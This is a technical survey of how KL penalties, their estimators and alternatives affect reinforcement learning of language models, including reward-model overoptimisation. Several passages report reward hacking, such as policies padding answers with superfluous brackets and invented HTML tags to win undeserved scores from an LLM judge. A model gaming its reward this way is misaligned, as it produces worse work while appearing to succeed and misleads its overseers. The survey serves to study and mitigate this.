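Gao and colleagues ran most of their experiments without a KL penalty because it had not helped. When they varied the penalty's coefficient, the gold score depended only on the policy's KL from its starting point. The penalty made the policy stop moving sooner, much like ending training early. It did raise the small reward model's score at a given KL. This is expected from the formula, since the tilted distribution has the highest measured reward for its KL, whether or not the measurement is right. Gao and colleagues warn that the result may depend heavily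 on their training settings. PPO also limits how far each update can move the policy, so even their runs without a penalty were somewhat constrained.

If reward models mostly have light tails, the fall in the gold score needs explaining. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are not independent, so text that earns an undeserved reward may also be worse. They also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

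### Does the penalty limit reward hacking?

The strongest recent evidence that a KL penalty helps comes from Ackermann and colleagues. On AlpacaFarm, policies trained without a penalty won 12.8%, 21.7% and 44.2% of comparisons at the three model sizes, between 4 and 9 percentage points less than with a tuned KL penalty. The researchers stopped each run early based on its win rate during training, so the penalty seems to have improved results beyond what early stopping achieved.

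They also trained Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, with two kinds of reward. One came from fixed rules for correctness and format, and the other came from a small language model that judged each answer with access to the correct solution. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Training | Rules, 0.5B | Rules, 1.5B | Judge, 0.5B | Judge, 1.5B |
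|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| No penalty | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Penalty on gradient size | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

Without a KL penalty, policies learned to get undeserved rewards from the judge by adding superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags, and the larger policy almost stopped solving problems. The penalty prevented this collapse. With rule-based rewards, which are much harder to exploit, the penalty either made no difference or limited the policy's improvement.

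*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) studies training that rewards a model for its own certainty. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.005 slowed the growth of certainty and the loss of entropy, but did not stop performance from deteriorating.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found no benefit from a KL penalty. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge that did not reason before scoring, and used a much larger model as the gold standard. Policies trained with coefficients of 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1 all showed similar reward hacking. But even the largest of these is a weak penalty, because GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation within a group. At β = 0.1, the optimal policy still shifts probability very strongly towards an answer that scores one standard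 deviation higher than another. Penalties of the usual size therefore failed against this judge, but the experiment did not test whether a stronger one would have worked.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from how unlikely the hack is under the reference. Moving all of a policy's probability to a set of answers that the reference gives with probability p incurs a KL penalty of β · log(1/p). At β = 0.1, the penalty for the sequence that Kwa and colleagues found for Starling would be 134 units of reward, which easily rules it out. The penalty is only 0.46 for a flaw that already appears in one in a hundred of the reference's answers.

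Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, analyse hacks of this kind. In their model, the reference policy usually gives a good answer, with true reward 0, and occasionally gives one of many bad answers, with true reward −1. A judge scores the good answer correctly but overrates the bad ones. If 1% of the reference's answers are bad and the judge gives them a reward of 1, its mean squared error under the reference is only 0.04. Yet the optimal policy under the judge's reward gives bad answers 2.7% of the time at β = 1, 60% at β = 0.2 and over 99% at β = 0.1. This happens without heavy-tailed errors, since all the rewards lie between −1 and 1.

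For any β, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's odds between answers with equal rewards. Among the answers that a verifier accepts, the optimal policy is therefore wrong as often as the reference. Li, Pandey and Chen (*Wrong the Same Way*, 2026) tested the consequences with a tiny network that learned single-digit multiplication, where they could compute every probability exactly. Under the reference, about 13% of accepted answers were wrong.

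When the verifier accepted each wrong answer on only one of 64 problems, training without a KL penalty reduced the share of wrongly accepted answers to about 2%. The verifier rejected the same wrong answer on the other problems, and because the network uses the same weights for every problem, those rejections also made the answer less likely where the verifier accepted it. A penalty with β = 0.3 returned the share to the reference's value and lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%. When the verifier accepted the same wrong answer on every problem, GRPO without a penalty raised the share by 66 percentage points on average, and staying near the reference would have been much better. The penalty thus helps only if the reference's mix of right and wrong answers is better than the one training would reach without it.

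Several groups try to address the reward's errors directly. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) argues that a KL penalty narrows the range of policies, but training still optimises the wrong reward within that range. Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume that much reward hacking comes from errors that reverse an update, so that training makes a bad answer more likely instead of less. Their method gives less weight to an answer if a small change in the reward model's final layer would reverse that answer's update. It beat the other methods they tested in most settings.

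Dandapanthula and colleagues instead ask which answers experts should label to correct a judge. Labelling answers sampled from the reference is inefficient when errors are rare. In their example with 100 different bad answers, each appears once in 10,000 samples, so 7,000 labels miss about half of them, and the optimal policy at β = 0.1 still gives a bad answer over 99% of the time. They propose envelope sampling, which favours answers that a policy might produce after training on some plausible correction of the judge. Labelling about 1,500 envelope samples finds all 100 bad answers with 95% probability. In their experiments on clinical notes and on a sycophancy task, correcting the judge with envelope samples reduced reward hacking, while using the same number of reference samples did not.

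## Estimating, weakening and dropping the penalty in reasoning training

The tilted distribution maximises expected reward minus β times the reverse KL. A training run optimises that objective only if its updates follow the objective's gradient on average, and in reasoning training they often don't. Summing the KL over every possible answer is infeasible, so training software estimates it from sampled answers. GRPO uses the estimate in a way that pushes the policy towards a different target. Many developers drop the penalty altogether by setting β to zero.

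### Two estimates of the same quantity

Suppose the policy has sampled an answer y. The two common estimates of the reverse KL are

K1(y) = log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

K3(y) = K1(y) + π_ref(y) / π(y) − 1

The reverse KL is by definition the average of K1 under π. K3 adds a correction that averages zero, because the ratio π_ref(y)/π(y) has an average of Σ π_ref(y) = 1 under π. Both estimates are therefore right on average. (The names come from a 2020 note by John Schulman. K2 is half the square of K1.)

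In the running example, A, B and C have rewards 0, 1 and 2. The estimates for the partway policy from the discussion of DPO are as follows.

| Answer | π_ref | π | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.55 | −0.241 | 0.032 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.182 | 0.016 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.099 | 0.432 |

Weighted by π, both columns average 0.087. K3 varies much less from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of 0.15 compared with 0.46, and is never negative. For longer answers, the software computes the estimate at each token and adds the results.

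### In the reward or in the loss

A developer can subtract β times the estimate from the reward and treat it as a plain number, as Ouyang and colleagues did. GRPO instead adds β times the estimate to the loss and differentiates through it. To see what each choice does, write K for either estimate and apply the product rule to its average:

∇ Σ_y π(y) · K(y) = Σ_y K(y) · ∇π(y) + Σ_y π(y) · ∇K(y)

= E[ K(y) · ∇ log π(y) ] + E[ ∇K(y) ]

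Reinforcement learning multiplies each answer's reward by ∇ log π(y), so a KL estimate in the reward contributes the first term. A KL estimate in the loss contributes only the second, because differentiating it on fixed samples ignores how the weights affect which answers the model samples.

For K1, the second term is the average of ∇ log π(y), which equals Σ ∇π(y). This sum is zero because the probabilities always add up to one. Putting K1 in the reward therefore gives the whole gradient of the reverse KL, while putting it in the loss only adds noise.

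For K3, differentiating gives ∇K3 = (1 − π_ref/π) · ∇ log π. Its average is

E[ ∇K3(y) ] = 0 − Σ_y π_ref(y) · ∇ log π(y) = ∇ KL(π_ref ‖ π)

K3 in the loss thus gives the gradient of the forward KL, even though K3 estimates the reverse KL. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, show that this match is accidental. Multiplying the correction π_ref/π − 1 by any constant c keeps the estimate right on average but also multiplies the expected gradient by c, so the gradient vanishes at c = 0 and doubles at c = 2.

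Putting K3 in the reward is worse. Its average gradient is that of the reverse KL minus that of the forward KL, so the policy is rewarded for increasing the forward KL. Close to the reference, the two KLs almost cancel. The partway policy has a reverse KL of 0.087 and a forward KL of 0.068, which leaves a penalty of only 0.019. For the tilted distribution at β = 0.25, they are 2.54 and 3.70, so the penalty becomes a bonus of 1.16 nats. This objective has no maximum, because the forward KL grows without limit as A's probability approaches zero.

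Adding K3 to both the reward and the loss gives the right gradient, because it supplies both terms of the product rule. K2 in the loss also works for a single choice, since its derivative is K1 · ∇ log π. Liu, Liu and colleagues prove that this matches using K1 in the reward when the answers come from the current policy. K2 can give the right gradient even though it is a biased estimate of the KL, so a formula's accuracy as an estimate is a poor guide to whether it belongs in the loss.

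### GRPO's penalty, one token at a time

If every answer were a single token, GRPO's penalty would lead to the forward-KL optimum. At β = 1 this is (0.33, 0.22, 0.44), compared with (0.40, 0.39, 0.21) for the tilted distribution. Tang and Munos confirmed the difference in simulations with a small set of answers. The policy settled at the forward-KL optimum with K3 in the loss, while with the correct gradient it came closer to the tilted distribution when they sampled more answers per update.

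For longer answers, the gradient at each prefix s equals the gradient of KL(π_ref(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)), the forward KL between next-token distributions. The prefixes are sampled from the policy, whereas the forward KL between whole answers uses prefixes sampled from the reference. The update also omits the effect of early tokens on later penalties. Tang and Munos conclude that this update is not even a partial gradient of any existing divergence between whole answers.

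Suppose again that A begins with the token u, and that B and C begin with v. After v, the forward-KL formula gives C a conditional probability of 0.41 at β = 1, so the expected reward after v is 1.41. With rewards of 0 for u and 1.41 for v, the same formula gives v a probability of 0.63 as the first token. Training therefore settles at probabilities of (0.37, 0.37, 0.26) for A, B and C, which matches neither of the two optima above. Unlike the tilted distribution, GRPO's target depends on how the vocabulary splits an answer into tokens.

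K3 can also become very large on rare tokens. If the reference gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the policy has lowered it to 0.0001, then K1 is −8.5 when that token appears, while K3 is about 4,990. Even with a coefficient of 0.0001, the penalty then adds about 0.5 to the token's loss.

### The four combinations in real training

In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) tested both estimates in both places. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. They used the initial model as the reference and sampled five answers per question from the current policy.

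| Setting | What the gradient follows on average | Training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Reverse KL | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Nothing | Unstable at several values of β |
| K3 in the reward | Reverse KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| K3 in the loss | Forward KL at each prefix | Stable |

With K1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 but not at 1, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether it was stable at 0.1. The stable runs scored about the same as runs without a penalty, as expected from a term whose gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that noise in this gradient caused the instability in the other runs. They attribute the collapses with K3 in the reward to bias and variance, and the hidden bonus for moving away from the reference policy is probably a large part of that bias.

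K1 in the reward, which gives the correct gradient, beat K3 in the loss on all the test sets. For Qwen at β = 0.05, the average relative improvement was 6.2% on two mathematics tests and 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama, it was 15.9% in mathematics and 3.7% in the sciences, so the improvement was not consistently larger outside the training domain.

Part of the gain from putting K1 in the reward may come from a looser constraint at the same β. Lower values of β gave better scores with both methods, and the policies trained with K3 in the loss stayed closer to the reference in forward KL. Comparing the methods at equal distance from the reference, or each at its own best β, would separate the two explanations.

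In a shorter experiment at β = 0.1, Shah and colleagues also added each estimate to both the reward and the loss. All the settings with a correct gradient performed similarly and beat K3 in the loss alone, so K3 itself is not the problem. The experiments don't show that these tasks needed a penalty, though. When trained to predict the inputs and outputs of programs, Qwen3-4B did best without one.

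### Answers from an older policy

Large training runs often generate answers on some machines while others update the weights, so the answers come from a slightly older policy. None of the four settings then has the right gradient. K1 in the loss no longer even averages zero, because

E_{y∼π_old}[ ∇ log π(y) ] = −∇ KL(π_old ‖ π)

Minimising this term drives the policy away from the one that wrote the answers.

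Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle, with a β of 0.005 and three degrees of delay. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss both kept training stable. Training was unstable with the other two settings and with no penalty. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern on MATH, where K1 in the reward again scored higher than K3 in the loss. So a penalty can stabilise training on old answers even if its gradient is wrong, provided the gradient points in roughly the right direction. Shah and colleagues add that regularly resetting the reference can close the gap between runs with and without a penalty.

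### Clipping the log ratio

Because a few sampled answers can have extreme log ratios, some implementations clip these ratios to between −τ and τ. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (Tang, Chen and He, 2026) compares the objective value that a developer measures, using a learned reward and a clipped penalty, with the true value under the exact penalty. The gap is at most the sum of three errors.

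The first comes from sampling. With n prompts, k answers per prompt, rewards between 0 and 1 and a policy fixed in advance, it is at most

(1 + 2βτ) · [ √(L / (2n)) + √(L / (2nk)) ], where L = log(4/δ)

with probability 1 − δ. For 1,000 prompts, eight answers each, β = 0.05, τ = 10 and 95% confidence, this is 0.13. Eight times as many answers per prompt would lower it only to 0.11, while eight times as many prompts would lower it to 0.045. A higher clipping threshold loosens the bound, because each answer can then contribute a larger penalty.

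The second error comes from the reward model and is at most the root-mean-square reward error times the square root of a coverage coefficient. The same product bounds reward errors in the analysis of χPO. The third error is β times the average change that clipping makes to the log ratio. More data can't remove it, so Tang and colleagues describe the choice of τ as a trade-off between noise and bias.

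Clipping also changes which policies score well. Suppose C has a reference probability of one in a million, and β = 1. Always answering C incurs an exact penalty of 13.8 nats, giving a total score of −11.8. With clipping at τ = 1, the penalty is only 1 nat and the score is 1, higher than the 0.37 achieved by the optimum under the exact penalty. The clipped penalty would still be 1 nat if the reference gave C zero probability. The clipped objective therefore no longer confines the policy to the reference's support, and its optimum is not the tilted distribution.

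### Reasons for dropping the penalty

DAPO, a variant of GRPO that Yu and colleagues published in 2025, has no KL penalty. Shah and colleagues summarise the case for dropping it as more exploration and lower memory use. Without the penalty, the training system doesn't have to store the reference model or run it on every sampled answer. A reference model with 7 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes 14 gigabytes.

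Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) also make the exploration argument in *Learning When to Think*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to begin each response by choosing a quick answer, brief reasoning or long reasoning. The initial model never makes this choice unprompted, so they set β to zero to avoid pulling the policy back towards its old behaviour. On 500 held-out MATH problems, the average response length fell from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens, and accuracy fell from 79.6% to 78.2%.

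Kassenaar and colleagues did not run the same training with a penalty, but the exact formula suggests that a small one would have subtracted little from the reward. If the reference gave the new opening token a probability of one in a million, always producing it would add 13.8 nats of KL, which at β = 0.001 subtracts 0.014 from the reward. The harder problem is that the model would almost never sample the token, which they solved by forcing some responses into each mode early in training. The exploration argument is stronger for larger coefficients, for changes at many tokens in a response, and for sampled penalties that exceed the true KL.

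### Training that fails without it

*Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) reports the clearest collapse after removing a penalty. Kaddour trained tiny transformers from scratch to reverse a sequence of binary tokens, and rewarded them only when the whole output was correct. The table gives the percentage of sequences with at least one mistake.

| Sequence length | GRPO with KL penalty | GRPO without | TPO |
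|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 14.5 | 66.6 | 6.9 |
| 8 | 27.6 | 92.5 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 30.0 | over 95 | 6.1 |
| 10 | 50.4 | over 95 | 7.4 |

The penalty here, with a coefficient of 0.04, measured the distance from the policy that had just generated the batch, not from a fixed reference. GRPO took several gradient steps on each batch, and the penalty kept those steps from moving the policy too far. When Kaddour ignored groups whose answers all had the same reward, the error in one test rose from 6.3% to 29.7%. These groups provide no reward signal, but their penalty still pulls the policy back. The experiment is therefore good evidence for limiting each update, but it provides little evidence about staying near the initial model.

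Kaddour's own method, target policy optimisation (TPO), uses the tilting formula directly. It samples a small group of answers, standardises their rewards to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and computes

q_i = p_i · exp(u_i) / Σ_j p_j · exp(u_j)

where p_i is answer i's share of the group's total probability under the policy that generated it, and u_i is its standardised reward. The sum in the denominator has only as many terms as the group has answers, so here Z is trivial to compute. For a group containing A, B and C once each, with the usual reference probabilities, the target is (0.33, 0.40, 0.27). The policy then trains to match this target, and the next batch starts from the new policy. The tilts accumulate as they do with reference resets, so the method has no lasting tie to the initial model either.

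*GUI-Libra* (2026) gives evidence for using a fixed reference in models that operate graphical interfaces. Lowering β from 0.005 to zero sharply reduced the policy's entropy in a 7-billion-parameter agent. For checkpoints trained without the penalty, scores on recorded steps were also less predictive of success on live tasks. Developers who can't run live tests often may value that predictability even if the penalty reduces reward somewhat.

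### The cost of a stronger penalty

If a weak penalty fails to stop a decline, a developer can raise β. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *ARMOR*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on the 2024 AIME competition problems began to fall, although its reward on the training problems was still rising. They then went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference policy, and continued training with four values of β.

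At β = 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but the model stopped improving. The results were similar with K2 and K3 in the loss. Using the original base model as the reference made performance deteriorate quickly, as expected, since that penalty pulls the policy back towards a weaker model.

A decline at small β is consistent with the formula. With DAPO's standardised rewards, as with GRPO's, even β = 0.1 barely constrains the optimum on the training problems, and the objective does not include the competition problems.

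Huang and colleagues also measured both directions of the KL after 100 further steps. Raising β reduced the reverse KL sharply but the forward KL much more slowly. They attribute this to the reverse KL being mode-seeking, but their main runs used K3 in the loss, and K3's gradient at each prefix is that of the forward KL. A better explanation, which also fits Li and colleagues' comparison of divergences, is that the penalty no longer affects solutions that the policy has stopped producing.

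Their remedy, ARMOR, fits this explanation. It adds one correct answer from the reference to each group of sampled answers, so that the update always includes a solution the reference can produce. It also replaces the policy's probabilities in the update with a mixture of the policy's and the reference's. The added answers alone stabilised training, while the mixture alone raised the peak but did not prevent the eventual decline. With both changes and about 200 more steps, average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 45.8% for this model and from 45.6% to 54.3% for Qwen3-8B-Base. The researchers chose checkpoints by their scores on one of the three benchmarks, so these gains may be somewhat overstated, but accuracy also rose on the other two.

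### Where training goes at β = 0

Without the KL penalty, the reference policy affects training only as the starting point. If correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect answers get 0, every policy that always answers correctly is optimal, and the path of training determines which one the model approaches.

For a softmax policy over whole answers, this path has a simple description. Let w(y) be the exponential of y's logit, W the sum of all these weights, and μ the success rate. Under gradient ascent on expected reward, the logit of a correct answer rises at the rate π(y) · (1 − μ). The reciprocal 1/w(y) therefore falls at the rate

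(1 − μ) · π(y) / w(y) = (1 − μ) / W

which is the same for every correct answer. The difference between the reciprocals of two correct answers never changes.

Suppose that B and C are correct, and the initial weights equal the reference probabilities. The reciprocal of C's weight then exceeds that of B's by 1/0.05 − 1/0.25 = 16 throughout training. C's weight therefore stays below 1/16, while B's grows without limit as the success rate approaches 1. Training slowly converges to always answering B, the correct answer that was more likely at the start. This is the limit of the widening odds that Sinha and colleagues described. If B and C had started with equal weights, their weights would have stayed equal.

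If β is positive but arbitrarily small, a policy trained to convergence instead approaches the reference conditioned on correctness, (0, 0.83, 0.17). Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe the same contrast for reasoning strategies in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*. In their model, a policy first picks a strategy and then writes an answer. They state that unpenalised training collapses to the valid strategies with the highest initial probability, while a vanishing penalty preserves the base model's preferences among the surviving strategies.

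Their theorem also covers prompts outside the training set, which the standard objective does not constrain. It scores each strategy on a new prompt by summing the prompt's similarities to the training prompts where that strategy is valid. As β approaches zero, only the strategies with the highest score remain. Suppose a new problem has similarity 0.6 to a training problem that algebra solves and 0.3 to one that exhaustive search solves. Only algebra remains, even if only search would solve the new problem. The proof assumes fixed features and training prompts that do not overlap with one another, so it identifies a mechanism for forgetting but does not predict how much a real network would forget.

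Cheng and colleagues looked for such concentration in Qwen3-14B-Base before and after GRPO training on mathematics. Across 240 questions with 16 answers each, the average number of distinct strategies per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. However, 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy absent from the base model's 16 answers to the same question. These strategies may not be new, since 16 samples can easily miss a strategy that the base model uses only occasionally.

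Lambert reports a more reassuring view from Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, who call it "RL's razor". Among policies that solve a new task, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers favours those close to the original model in KL, even without a penalty. In their experiments, the forward KL from the original model on the new task predicted how much the model forgot, with an R² of 0.96. The example supports this as a tendency but not an exact rule. Always answering B has a reverse KL of 1.39 nats from the reference, compared with 3.00 for always answering C. But the closest policy that is always correct is the conditioned reference, at 1.20 nats, and unpenalised training does not converge to it.

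### What open-weight developers do in 2026

According to Lambert, the KL penalty towards a reference model is disappearing from the training of models that use tools. The GLM-5 team removed it "to accelerate RL improvement". Moonshot AI's recipes from Kimi K2 to Kimi K3 have neither a KL penalty nor a reference policy. For TMax, a recipe for terminal agents, Lambert and colleagues compared training with and without the penalty. A small penalty made collapses less severe but lowered the reward, and they chose no penalty (β = 0).

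These developers still limit how far the policy moves, but they measure the movement from a different starting point. The urgent problem is drift between the policy that generates the answers and the one that learns from them. An agent may take more than 20 turns to finish a task, its answers may come from an older policy, and the software that generates text can assign slightly different probabilities from the software that trains the model. In the TMax experiments, instability was absent when tasks took fewer than five turns and grew once they took more than 10.

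PPO addresses this drift by limiting the ratio between a token's new and old probabilities, but that ratio can be a poor measure of how much the distribution has changed. If a token's probability rises from 0.001 to 0.003, the ratio is 3, although the probability has risen by only 0.002. If it rises from 0.50 to 0.59, the ratio is only 1.18, although the rise is 0.09. Divergence proximal policy optimisation (DPPO), another 2026 method in Lambert's lecture, uses the difference in probability instead and leaves a token out of the update when the estimated divergence is too large. GLM-5 and the Kimi models also exclude tokens whose probabilities differ too much between generation and training.

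Some training software still uses the older penalty. The open-instruct library applies a fixed β of 0.05 in the loss, though Lambert also shows a healthy run from the same library with β = 0. In that run, the KL from the initial model rose and then fluctuated while the reward kept increasing. Lambert attributes the wider move away from the penalty to verifiable rewards being much harder to over-optimise than learned reward models, which makes the penalty less necessary.
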